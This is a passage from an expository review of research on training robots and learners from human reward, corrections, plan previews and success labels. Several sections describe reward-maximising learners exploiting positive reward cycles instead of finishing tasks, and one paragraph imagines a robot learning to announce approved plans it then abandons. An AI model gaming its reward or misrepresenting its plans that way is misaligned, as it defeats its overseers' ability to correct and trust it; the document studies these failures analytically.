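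In the third set, the learners actually learned. This set had three versions with 180 people each. In one, the learners were dogs that chose a random move 20% of the time. In another, the dogs never moved at random. In the last, the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Each person trained one of six learners, of which four were reward-maximising and two were action-signalling. Training lasted ten game days of up to ten steps each.

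Trainers could teach every type of learner to stay on the path. The action-signalling learners usually went on to learn the whole task, but the reward-maximising ones often did not, because they kept moving around the path to collect more rewards. Learners that were better at maximising reward could do worse at the task. In all three versions, learners that planned ahead using a map of the tiles completed the task less often than those that worked by trial and error.

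The researchers measured success by the number of steps the learner took each day. They also looked at whether trainers adapted, and found no sign that they did. Trainers did not reduce rewards for intermediate steps more when the learner was exploiting those rewards. Among the dogs that sometimes moved at random, trainers even gave slightly more of these rewards to those that planned ahead.

The reward-maximising learners could have learned the task from a different trainer. In simulations, all six types of learner learned it from a program that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished walking backwards or entering the flower beds. A program that rewarded each correct step worked mainly with the action-signalling learners.

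### Does a cycle prove that the trainer meant a message?

Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments to communicate. The 2015 paper had already reported the experiments with 39 and 37 people, so it does not add independent evidence. It does add that only one of the 39 trainers gave feedback in the pattern that a reward-maximising learner needs.

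However, a trainer might intend a biscuit as an incentive and not notice the loop. Ho and colleagues say that positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. A programmer intends a reward function to be maximised, so a cycle in it does not show that the programmer was sending messages, and the same could be true of someone training a virtual dog. The questions about what dogs prefer only partly answer this objection, because a trainer could know that a dog would enjoy a sequence of treats and scoldings without foreseeing that it would plan a route to get them.

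The third set of experiments is harder to explain away, because those trainers watched the loops happen and kept rewarding them. They may still not have understood why the dog kept turning round. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, 2020) tested whether more information would help, by showing people in real time how each possible response would change a reward-maximising learner's internal state. This only weakly helped them teach.

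The first experiment also shows that trainers can mean different things by a reward. Fifteen trainers gave feedback that closely matched the action-signalling pattern of rewarding correct moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction. Most of these 16 understood the task, since 11 mentioned going to the house when the researchers asked what they were teaching. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" first, or telling the dog which tiles were allowed. A learner that takes each reward to mean "this was the best move" would misinterpret their feedback.

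A reward can be both an incentive and a message. Ho and colleagues point out that a treat can easily mean "correct" because the learner likes treats, and that few people would think of using a shock to mean "correct". They also cite studies in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that they understood why they were punished. This suggests that people punish each other partly to send a message, but the experiments did not test whether the same is true when people punish robots.

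The results show how algorithms behave more clearly than they show what trainers mean by their rewards. A learner that maximised the total reward from its trainers would often have learned the wrong behaviour, whatever the trainers intended.

### Why short-sighted learners worked

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) looked at the discount factors in earlier systems that learned from human trainers, and emailed some of the designers to find out what they had used. They were the first to point out that these systems usually discounted future rewards more steeply than systems with programmed rewards, where the discount factor is rarely below 0.9. With human rewards, it was usually between 0.7 and 0.9, and in TAMER it was 0. One system used 0.99, but it took a new step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was 200 steps ahead and counted for only 13%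 of its value (0.99²⁰⁰).

They suspected that the trainers' generosity was the cause. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. This included eight people whose Tetris programs could not clear even ten lines per game. If most feedback is positive, some loop is likely to have a positive total, and a learner with a high discount factor will prefer repeating that loop to finishing the task.

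To test this, Knox and Stone took models of the rewards given by 19 of the car trainers and let a program learn from each model with different discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the top of the hill. With 0.99, 18 models still led to that result. The programs that failed at the task collected more predicted human reward than those that succeeded, so they failed because of their learning objective, not because they pursued it badly.

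The 19 people had trained myopic programs, though, and might have given different rewards to a program that looked ahead. So Knox and Stone ran another experiment with live trainers. A simulated robot had to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 steps, and the task ended when the robot reached the water. After the researchers removed incomplete or unsuitable sessions, 42 trainers remained, divided among discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1.

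The robots did worse as the discount factor rose, although the trainers adapted to some extent. With a discount factor of 0, every trainer gave mostly positive reward, while with 0.99 or 1 most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the 0.9 group said the robot hardly responded to the reward key and only the punishment key worked. But their adaptation was seldom enough. Knox and Stone later checked the trainers' reward models and found a positive reward cycle in 35 of the 42 models (83%), including half of the models from trainers who had given mostly punishment.

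The two results are compatible, even though these trainers adapted and those in the study by Ho and colleagues apparently did not. Knox and Stone measured the overall balance of reward and punishment, while Ho and colleagues measured rewards for correct intermediate steps. A trainer can punish mistakes more harshly without reducing the rewards that make a loop worthwhile.

A myopic learner avoids cycles because it ignores later rewards. At the door, going through is worth 1 and stepping back is worth 0, so it goes through. It also works under either reading of human reward, because both types of learner take the action with the most approval when the discount factor is 0. TAMER's success is therefore not evidence that trainers think of their presses as incentives. Chuang's experiment fits this account, because people taught reward-maximising learners fairly efficiently when the discount factor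 was low and the learner changed quickly in response to each press.

The disadvantage of TAMER is that the trainer has to micromanage the robot, which takes more work the longer the task is. If a trainer in the maze gives a single +1 when the robot reaches the water, the first of the 19 steps is worth about 0.83 with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.15 with 0.9 and less than 0.002 with 0.7. With a discount factor of 0, as in TAMER, the trainer has to reward the other 18 steps as well.

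### Tasks that don't end

In the corridor, the robot avoids the door partly because going through it stops any further reward. Knox and Stone therefore tried removing the end of the task. When the robot reached the water, it went straight back to the start and continued, and its algorithm treated the whole session as one long task.

In the corridor, if the robot returns to the far end each time it goes through the door, it can earn +1 on every step by always moving forward. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, compared with 4.74 for stepping back and forth, so the robot now gets more reward by going through the door.

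*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) reports the first known case of a learner with a high discount factor and fairly long time steps learning successfully from live human reward alone. The algorithm, VI-TAMER, learned a model of the trainer's rewards in the same way as TAMER. It then used a map of the maze to calculate the long-term value of every cell, about 40 times per step. Of 23 trainers, 19 taught the robot to reach the water five times within 300 steps when the discount factor was 0.99, compared with 14 of 20 when it was 0.9.

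The robots with high discount factors had also learned more than a single route. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained ones from each of ten cells off the best route, and 18 of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99 found the water from all ten. The researchers then blocked the best route just before its end. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of the 14 with a discount factor of 0.9 and none with a lower one. A myopic robot has learned only which step to take in each cell, so it has no alternative when that step is blocked. Some of the difference may come from how often the robots visited these cells during training.

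Removing the end of the task does not help with every style of training. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for any step along the corridor, in either direction, much as 16 of the dog trainers did. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking back and forth is then worth 10, the same as going through the door repeatedly, so the robot has no reason to deliver the coffee.

A robot that plans to maximise its trainer's reward can do badly when the task is too large for it to evaluate every state. Knox and Stone tested a version of VI-TAMER that planned only from the robot's current position, as it would have to in a larger world. Robots that evaluated the whole maze took 93 steps on average to reach the water for the first time, while those that planned locally took 272. The robot gave unexplored cells a value of 0, and because trainers are generous with reward, the cells it already knew had higher values.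 It therefore tended to stay where it had already collected rewards.

One might instead convert every press into a punishment, so that the robot hurries to finish. This works if the robot can finish only by succeeding. Knox and Stone also tested a maze with a pit closer to the start than the water was, where falling in sent the robot back to the beginning. If every step loses the robot points and the pit ends the attempt, the robot can stop losing points soonest by jumping in. A robot carrying a cup of coffee could likewise end its task early by dropping the cup.

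In that maze, when the task ended at the water or the pit, the robots that planned only locally succeeded more often than those that evaluated everything. Knox and Stone suspect that the better planners were more likely to find the cycles. In the virtual garden, too, learners that planned ahead did worse than those that worked by trial and error.

Knox and Stone recommend that current applications either use myopic learning or treat a task as continuous even when it naturally has an end. They expect the greatest future gains to come from learners that look ahead.

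### When maximising human reward works

The robots in the continuous maze learned the task by maximising human reward, and they could have done so even if their trainers meant the reward as a message. If trainers give +1 for correct steps and −1 for wrong ones, a robot in a continuous task collects the most reward by taking only correct steps. Maximising reward therefore works when the task is set up so that it leads to the same behaviour as following the trainer's message.

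GUIDE also maximised long-term reward and did well, but it is a less direct test because part of its reward came from the game itself. Its success does not show that the trainers' scores alone would have been safe to maximise.

Maximising also works if people reward only the end result. A success label after each attempt leaves no intermediate rewards to collect, so it cannot create the loop at the door. The simulated trainer that taught all six learners in the garden used a similar approach. A designer who can tell people how to give feedback can therefore avoid these loops, but trainers left to choose their own method have mostly created them.

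An action-signalling learner has the same weakness that the blocked maze exposed in myopic learners. If it considers every possible policy equally likely, it can't use the right move on one tile to infer the right move on the next. The virtual garden had 2,592 possible policies. Ho and colleagues also tested a learner that considered only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile were worth −1, 0 or +1. In principle, this learner could infer from a trainer's messages that the house is the goal, then plan a new route if something blocked the path. But people took longer to teach it, because it at first interpreted rewards for walking along the path as a sign that the path itself was the goal.

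## Can a trainer reward or punish what a robot is about to do?

The learners described so far apply every press to something the robot has already done, but trainers don't always wait for the robot to act. Thomaz and colleagues built a video game called Sophie's Kitchen to find out what people do when they can reward a learner at any moment. Most players rewarded actions that had not happened yet.

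### Sophie's Kitchen

Sophie is a simulated robot that learns to bake a cake. It stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can turn, pick up an object, put one down, or use one object on another. To succeed, it must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The game has about 10,000 states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, automatically earn a reward of −1 and restart the attempt.

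Eighteen people played, and their experience of machine learning varied widely. They dragged the mouse up to send a positive message and down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to +1. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback and said that players could not tell Sophie what to do. The learner had a discount factor of 0.75 and did not use the information about which object the player had clicked on. All but one player succeeded in teaching it.

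For eight players, fewer than half of the object messages were about the object Sophie had just used, though most would have been if the players had meant them as feedback. The clearest evidence of anticipatory rewards is that 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing the shelf. No step in the recipe leaves an empty bowl there, so a reward for the bowl could only mean "use this next".

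The learner could not interpret rewards meant for an action it had not yet taken. Suppose Sophie has just put the eggs back on the shelf, and the player rewards the bowl to suggest picking it up. The learner raises the value of putting the eggs back.

Players also gave more reward than punishment, with 69.8% of their messages positive on average. Most favoured positive messages even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Others may have given up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect, since this type of learner doesn't show that it has learned from a punishment until it returns to the same state.

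The players' tactics changed as they worked out how Sophie learned. The researchers expected people to lose interest and give fewer rewards, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session. In interviews, players said they gave more once they realised that their feedback was helping. Many also tried the object messages early on but stopped after noticing that clicking on an object made no difference. If people can judge a robot's plans, the robot therefore has to respond visibly, or they may stop giving that feedback.

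### A separate channel for guidance

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal let players send a second kind of message by right-clicking an object, which drew a yellow square around it. Sophie paused briefly before each choice and, if a square appeared, chose at random among the actions involving that object. Ordinary rewards still applied to the action Sophie had just taken.

This guidance changes what the robot does next without changing how it values the action. If the player directs Sophie to the bowl, Sophie uses the bowl, and only the reward that follows affects the learned values. The player also gives guidance before the robot has chosen an action, so it is a suggestion rather than a judgment of the robot's plan.

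In a second study with players, Thomaz and colleagues found that guidance significantly improved learning on several measures. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing their 2008 journal article, reports that guidance reduced the number of actions Sophie needed by 39%. That figure comes from a single expert trainer, so it does not show how much guidance from an ordinary player would help.

MacQuarrie reports that in further experiments, players gave about equal amounts of positive and negative reward when they could aim a reward at Sophie itself instead of at the kitchen. When Sophie undid an action that the player had punished, it learned faster, and players felt less ignored. Undoing the action makes sense if the punishment is also about what the robot should do next. *Asymmetric interpretations of positive and negative human feedback* argues that negative feedback is about both the past action and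 intentions for future action.

### A robot that announces its next action

Knox and colleagues had also seen people give feedback too early when they tested TAMER informally. They suggested that trainers infer what the robot intends and react to that, much as an adult shouts at a child who is walking towards a dangerous street. The child has not done anything harmful yet. Their 2012 prototype for the robot Nexi lets the trainer judge a plan separately from the current action:

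1. While Nexi performs one action, the software plans the next one and predicts the state in which it will begin.
2. Nexi speaks the name of the planned action, such as "left".
3. The trainer has four buttons. Two reward or punish what Nexi is doing, and the other two reward or punish the announced plan.
4. The software applies each press on a plan button to recent announcements. It uses a second credit window, which works in the same way as the one for movements.
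5. Each judged plan becomes a training example, consisting of the predicted state, the planned action and its share of the reward. These examples join those from ordinary presses, and a single reward model learns from both.

Suppose the robot with the coffee is rolling towards the table. At 9.4 seconds, its announcement changes from "forward" to "let go", and at 10.0 seconds the trainer presses "bad plan". If the window covers delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the press applies to what the robot was announcing between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds. "Let go" occupied 0.4 of those 0.6 seconds, so it receives two-thirds of the −1, and the earlier plan to go forward receives one-third. The rolling receives nothing, though it would have received the whole punishment if the remote had only one "bad" button.

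The main benefit Knox and colleagues claim is that a robot can learn to avoid a catastrophe without causing one: "Intending the event is sufficient." The robot doesn't have to spill any coffee to learn not to let go too early. They also noticed that Nexi lost more time to a bad move than the move itself took, because the robot then had to return to where it had been. However, a trainer can punish a plan only if they foresee that it is bad. A trainer who doesn't notice that the table is wobbly will approve of a plan to set the cup down.

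The paper describes the design but does not compare training with and without feedback on plans. Knox and colleagues intended to run that comparison, but no results seem to have appeared, and in their 2013 study Nexi's remote had no buttons for judging plans. They also intended to replace the spoken words with movements of the eyes, head and torso, and to use the trainer's tone of voice to tell whether a comment was about a plan or a past action. The claimed benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from other systems.

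### Punishing a choice that never takes effect

A trainer who presses "bad plan" may be too late to change what the robot does. Other systems let a person stop the action. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a learner proposes an action at each step of an Atari game. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one and the learner receives a penalty. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a version that blocks the action without replacing it. The learner stays in the same state and receives an extremely negative reward.

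The software has to apply the penalty to the action the robot chose, even when the person makes it do something else. Suppose the coffee robot chooses "let go" too far from the table, and the person makes it roll forward instead. If the software applies the −1 to rolling forward, it punishes the correct action. The predicted reward for letting go stays the same while the one for rolling forward falls, so the robot becomes more likely to choose "let go" again.

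A learner that considers future rewards needs the penalty for another reason. After the person steps in, the robot is in the same state, *s′*, as if it had chosen to roll forward. If rolling forward earns no immediate reward and the penalty is *r*\*, the two choices are worth

*Q*(let go) = *r*\* + γ*V*(*s′*)

*Q*(roll forward) = 0 + γ*V*(*s′*)

The person saves the cup every time, so without a penalty, letting go is worth as much as rolling forward, and the robot has no reason to stop choosing "let go". A penalty of −1 makes letting go worth 1 less than rolling forward.

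Two of the researchers watched the learners for about four and a half hours, with the games slowed down so they could keep up. A program trained on their decisions then took over the blocking. No catastrophes occurred in Pong, where the learner had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. In Road Runner, where the learner had to avoid dying on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The learner sometimes died in new ways that the program did not recognise.

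The Pong results bear on whether a program can learn to avoid a harmful act just by intending it. Penalties made the program choose the forbidden move much less often, but even after mastering the game it still tried the move about once every hundred games. It stopped trying when the researchers switched off learning and made it always take its top-rated action. They concluded that the network kept partly forgetting the penalty as it learned other things. A comparison program that was penalized but not blocked kept causing catastrophes. A robot that has learned from being punished for its plans may therefore still need someone to stop it.

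Punishing plans also becomes slow once the robot rarely makes bad ones. The automatic blocker for Pong needed 120 examples of forbidden moves. At first, about one step in 166 was a forbidden move, and the person took 0.8 seconds to check each step, so collecting the examples took a little over four hours. A trained learner tried the forbidden move only about once in 100,000 steps. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days.

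They tested only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Some catastrophes result from mistakes made much earlier. If a robot is already moving too fast to stop without spilling the coffee, blocking its next action won't prevent the spill, and punishing that action won't teach it to slow down earlier, in the kitchen.

A person can also step in when a plan is merely poor. In *Leveraging Human Inputs in Interactive Machine Learning for Human Robot Interaction* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2017), two groups of 20 people taught a virtual robot to bake a cake. One group used a slider to reward each action afterwards. Many of them were frustrated because they knew what the robot should do but could not make it do it. For the other group, the robot stated its intention, and people could choose a different action or accept the plan by doing nothing. TAMER, by contrast, learns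 nothing when a person stays silent. The paper reports only how the first group used rewards, so it does not show which method taught the robot better.

### Making a plan readable

People can judge a plan only if they know what it is. Spoken words work for a robot with five actions, but it would be hard to describe the path of an arm through a cluttered kitchen in time for anyone to respond.

Before choosing an action, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each of its top-rated actions. If several actions were about equally good, it looked around for longer, which showed that it was uncertain and gave the player time to help. MacQuarrie reports that players who saw this gaze gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain and less when it wasn't.

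A robot can also show its goal through its motion. Legible motion lets an observer work out the goal early, while predictable motion is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. If two tables are side by side, the most efficient path to the left one may at first look almost the same as the path to the right one. A robot that moves legibly swings out to the left from the start, though this makes its path longer.

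*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this improves people's corrections. Sixty people each watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into holes 64 times, and could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they wanted. The arm moved predictably, legibly or illegibly (heading first for holes it did not plan to use). It planned to use the right hole 75% of the time for half of the people, and 25% of the time for the other half. The researchers told people that the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script.

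Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgement of whether a correction was necessary, though the study had only ten people in each condition and could have missed a modest effect. The robot's competence clearly affected their judgement. People failed to correct 11% of the incompetent robot's planned mistakes, compared with 3% of the competent robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections to 10% of the competent robot's good plans, compared with 2% of the incompetent robot's.

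When the motion was legible, people stepped in with an average of 16% of the path left for the competent robot, but only 4% for the incompetent one. The researchers had expected people to trust a competent robot and watch it less critically. They suggest that people instead held it to a higher standard and gave the incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt. People's feedback was inconsistent even when they could read the robot's plan, because they also responded to its record. This is a problem for systems that treat silence as approval, especially when the robot often makes mistakes.

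### Showing the path in advance

A display can show the trainer a robot's planned path. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a row of dots on a screen shows a simulated car's predicted path over the next second, and a person who sees a crash coming takes over with a gamepad. The program then learns that the person's action was better than the car's, both in the current state and in the next few predicted states, so it learns about dangerous places that the car never reached.

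After 10,000 steps of training with a person, the car completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best rival method. The person was in control for 29% of the steps, compared with 49% for that rival. To test which parts of the method mattered, the researchers replaced the person with a program that took over whenever the predicted path looked bad. Much of the benefit came from training on the plans the supervisor had rejected. With the program supervising, the full method succeeded on 81% of drives. This fell to 42% when the car only imitated the takeovers, and to 38% when the researchers kept the comparisons but replaced the car's rejected actions with random ones.

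Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, tried a similar method on a physical robot arm. The operator wears a headset that shows the gripper's planned path over the real workspace, and takes over if the path looks wrong. The software keeps planning and displaying new paths while the operator is in control, and the operator lets go when the displayed path looks right. The software pairs each rejected path, *A*⁻, with the movements that followed from the same starting point, *A*⁺. The last path displayed before the operator lets go counts as accepted, so the software doesn't use it as a bad example.

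The robot then learns from both halves of each pair. Let ℓ(*A*) be its imitation loss for a path, which is lower when its policy matches the path more closely. For each pair, training reduces

−log σ(β[ℓ(*A*⁻) − ℓ(*A*⁺)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The quantity falls as the policy moves towards the correction and away from the rejected plan. The robot also continues to learn from its original demonstrations.

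The researchers tested the preview and the training method separately. The table shows what percentage of 25 attempts succeeded after five episodes of correction.

| Task | Imitate corrections, no preview | Imitate corrections, with preview | Learn from pairs, no preview | Learn from pairs, with preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56 | 56 | 48 | 56 |
| Fold a towel | 48 | 40 | 36 | 68 |
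| Cook a carrot | 24 | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20 | 36 | 16 | 40 |
| Average | 37 | 40 | 31 | 54 |

The preview made little difference on average when the robot only imitated corrections, but a large difference when it also learned from rejected plans. One likely reason is that operators without a headset never saw the plans that the software recorded as rejected. They kept control because they had not finished correcting the robot, and some of the plans it made in the meantime may have been fine. With the preview, a rejected plan is much more likely to be one the operator considered bad.

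But this advantage disappeared when the researchers combined two episodes with a preview and three without. Learning from pairs then succeeded only 12% of the time on average, which was worse than with either type of data alone. Imitating the same mixed corrections succeeded 52% of the time, almost as often as the best method in the table. The preview had a more consistent effect on how the robots moved. Robots that learned from previewed corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away from an object when nothing had gone wrong. Operators without a preview often stepped in after a mistake, so their corrections included recoveries, which the robot copied.

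### When the judged plan is not the real one

Feedback on a plan depends on a prediction of the state in which the robot will act. Suppose the coffee robot predicts that it will reach the table and announces "let go". The trainer sees that its wheels are slipping and it will stop short, so they press "bad plan". The 2012 prototype would store this as a punishment for letting go at the table, which is where the robot should let go.

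Cai and colleagues added random noise to the predicted states to test how much error their method could tolerate. It still outperformed the other methods at driving and at wiping a table when the noise was a quarter of the size of the prediction, and at fitting a ring over a peg when the noise was an eighth. Slipping wheels might do more harm because they would shift every prediction in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel out.

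Looking further ahead also makes the feedback less accurate. Steering left may be right now but wrong half a second later. In the driving task, performance improved as the researchers applied each correction to more predicted states, up to four steps (0.4 seconds), and then declined. They prove a bound that describes this trade-off:

*J*(π_h) − *J*(π_n) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

The left side is how much worse the learner's policy performs than the person's. On the right, δ_dist measures the mismatch between the states in the training data and those the learner visits, δ_pref measures how often the stored preferences are wrong, and ε is the error left over from training. As corrections reach further ahead, δ_dist shrinks and δ_pref grows.

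The display may also differ from what the controller will do. The headset used by Jiang and colleagues shows 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds of movement, but the robot makes a new plan after ten steps. An operator might reject a path because of its last second, which the robot would probably have changed anyway, and the software would still count the whole path as bad. A wrong spoken announcement could be worse. If a fault makes the robot say "set the cup down" when its controller has selected "let go", the trainer approves the announcement, but the software adds the +1 to "let go".

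The illegible motion in the experiment by Wang and colleagues was also misleading, since the arm first headed for the wrong holes. It did not significantly reduce people's accuracy, but they could wait until the arm's real goal was clear, and usually stepped in near the end of its path. A trainer who has to judge a plan before the robot moves does not have the chance to watch its motion first.

A robot might also learn to display plans that people approve of without carrying them out. This could not easily happen in the 2012 prototype, because the announcement named the selected action and the robot had no separate way to learn what to say. If a designer uses approval to train the display itself, the robot could learn to announce "set the cup down", receive +1 and then drop the cup.

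Even an honest display could cause a problem if the robot maximises the total approval for its plans and can change them at any time. It could stop beside the table, announce that it will set the cup down, drop that plan and then announce it again, earning approval each time. This would be a positive reward cycle, so a robot that looks ahead might never deliver the coffee. No experiment with a physical robot seems to have tested either problem. One precaution would be to count approval of a plan only if the robot then carries it out.

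## Can a robot be taught by rewarding outcomes alone?

A trainer can wait until a robot's attempt is over and label it a success or a failure, rather than judging the robot's plans or movements. For the robot with the coffee, this success label is 1 if the full cup ends up on the table and 0 if it doesn't. The trainer doesn't have to react quickly or know which movement was at fault, but the algorithm then has to determine which earlier actions contributed to the result.

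### How one label reaches earlier actions

Many systems do this with a value function, which in the simplest case predicts the chance that an attempt will succeed. The program labels every moment of the attempt with the final outcome, and learns to predict that outcome from the robot's sensor readings at that moment.

Suppose the robot makes ten attempts. It grips the cup by the handle in five and by the rim in five, then rolls to the table and lowers the cup. Four of the handle attempts succeed, but only one of the rim attempts does. The predicted chance of success is therefore 0.5 before the grip, 0.8 after a handle grip and 0.2 after a rim grip. Rolling doesn't change the prediction. The change in the prediction after an action estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the robot usually does in that state.

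| Attempt | Label | Advantage of the grip | Advantage of rolling | Advantage of lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim grip, coffee spills | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Rim grip, cup lands by luck | 1 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Handle grip, cup lands | 1 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Handle grip, child knocks the table | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.8 |

The advantages in each row add up to the label minus the starting prediction of 0.5. In the first row, the coffee spills while the robot lowers the cup, but the grip gets more of the blame. *π\*0.6* (2025), a post by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives a real example. A robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle may struggle to insert it later, even though the mistake is in the grasp.

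The second and fourth rows show that luck affects only the score for the step where it occurs. The rim grip gets −0.3 even when the attempt succeeds, because the prediction averages over all the rim attempts. Over the five handle attempts, lowering the cup gets +0.2 four times and −0.8 once, which averages zero. This works only with enough attempts. If the robot had tried the rim grip once and been lucky, the program would predict certain success after a rim grip.

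Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, the company's research paper of the same name, applied the idea to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Their reward also counts time:

- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- −*C* at the last step of a failed attempt, where *C* is a large number
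- −1 at every other step

The value of a moment 100 steps before a success is therefore −100. To judge an action, the program calculates its advantage over the next 50 steps, which take one second. If the robot seemed to need 1,000 more steps and a second later seems to need 900, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, because the robot made two seconds' progress in one.

The program then marks each action "positive" or "negative", depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold. The model learns to reproduce every action together with its mark, including actions from failed attempts. When the robot is put to work, the researchers always give the model the "positive" mark, so it produces the kind of action that was marked positive in training.

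### What robots have learned from labels

The clearest test of labels without corrections was folding T-shirts and shorts. Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts on four robots, retrained the model, and then repeated both steps once. The robots succeeded more than 90% of the time after the first round, and after both rounds they folded about 50% more items per hour. The main gain was speed, because they could already fold most items before this training.

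A second test aimed to remove one bad habit. The robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. The paper presents this as learning without corrections, but its appendix lists more than 650 correction episodes for the same experiment, so the result is weaker evidence that labels alone are enough.

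For harder tasks, the researchers combined labels with corrections, in which an expert took control of the arms. They collected 414 espresso attempts without corrections and 429 with them. The robot then made more than twice as many drinks per hour and failed about half as often.

*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained only the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of a task. A small network adjusts the movements a large model outputs, and a person labels each attempt. Success on a task that involved driving a tiny screw rose from 20% to 65%. According to *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (Physical Intelligence, 2026), a robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable in two hours of training, and it was moving for only 15 minutes of that time. Half of its attempts were then faster than any of the human demonstrations.

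In this system, the label affects earlier predictions gradually. The last prediction moves towards the label, and each earlier prediction moves towards the one after it. If the coffee robot's program went through each attempt once, in order, the first success would change only the prediction for lowering the cup. The second would also change the prediction for the rolling, and the third would change the one for the grip. At 50 steps per second, the label's effect has to spread back through hundreds of steps. Two methods that worked one step at a time failed to learn the Ethernet task, while the method by Xu and colleagues, which treats ten steps as one action, learned it.

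One of the two that failed was HIL-SERL, which had done very well on other tasks. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected about 1,200 examples of success and failure for each task in around five minutes. They trained a classifier on these examples and used it to give the robot all its rewards. The robots also had 20 to 30 demonstrations of most tasks, and usually received live corrections. They reached 100% success on every task, including inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt. Robots that only imitated the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%.

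The largest recent project needs no value function. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots share what they learn, and operators only label attempts and reset the scene. When an attempt fails, the program takes about three seconds of video from just before the end and finds similar moments in successful attempts. The robots then practise imitating those moments more often. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. However, the program could miss a mistake like the bad grasp of the filter holder if it happened long before those three seconds.

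| Source and task | What people gave during this training | Amount of practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues, T-shirts and shorts | Labels | 600 attempts | Over 90% success, 50% more items per hour |
| Amin and colleagues, espresso | Labels and corrections | 843 attempts | Twice the output or more, about half the failures |
| Xu and colleagues, screw | Labels, some corrections, choice of when to start the trained part | 400 to 1,000 attempts per task | 20% to 65% success |
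| Luo and colleagues, assembly and other tasks | Examples for a classifier, demonstrations, corrections | 1 to 6 hours per task | 100% success, against 49.7% for imitation |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, phone packaging | Labels and resets | 96 robots | 79.2% to 98.3% success |

All of these robots learned from demonstrations first, and the fleet had also learned from corrections. Labels are rarely enough at the start. If the coffee robot never succeeds, every label is 0, so every prediction becomes 0 and no action has an advantage over any other. Labels alone have improved robots that already succeeded some of the time.

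### When a person rescues the attempt

Corrections help a robot reach its first successes, but they make the labels harder to interpret. Suppose the robot tilts the cup dangerously, the trainer takes over and levels it, and the coffee arrives safely. The episode is labeled 1, for success, so the value function learns that tilting the cup tends to end well.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) describes this problem, and *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating every part of a rescued attempt alike. Luo and colleagues advise trainers against repeated long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the predictions and can destabilise training. They got better results with short corrections, after which the robot continued alone.

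Amin and colleagues mark all of a person's corrections as "positive", whatever the value function predicts. This teaches the robot how to level a tilted cup, but does not by itself teach it that tilting the cup was a mistake. A penalty for each intervention, like the one Saunders and colleagues used, could teach it that.

### What a label saves and what it leaves out

A trainer can give a single label to a 200-second attempt at making an espresso, but still has other work to do. *HELP* (2026) identifies human labour as a central bottleneck in this kind of training, and divides the work between two operators who supervise twelve robots. One takes over when a robot needs skilled help, and the other watches the robots and resets the scenes. Labelling can require no human work if success is easy to detect. The review *Physical AI* (2026) notes that early large-scale projects focused on grasping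 because a robot can check by itself whether it is holding something.

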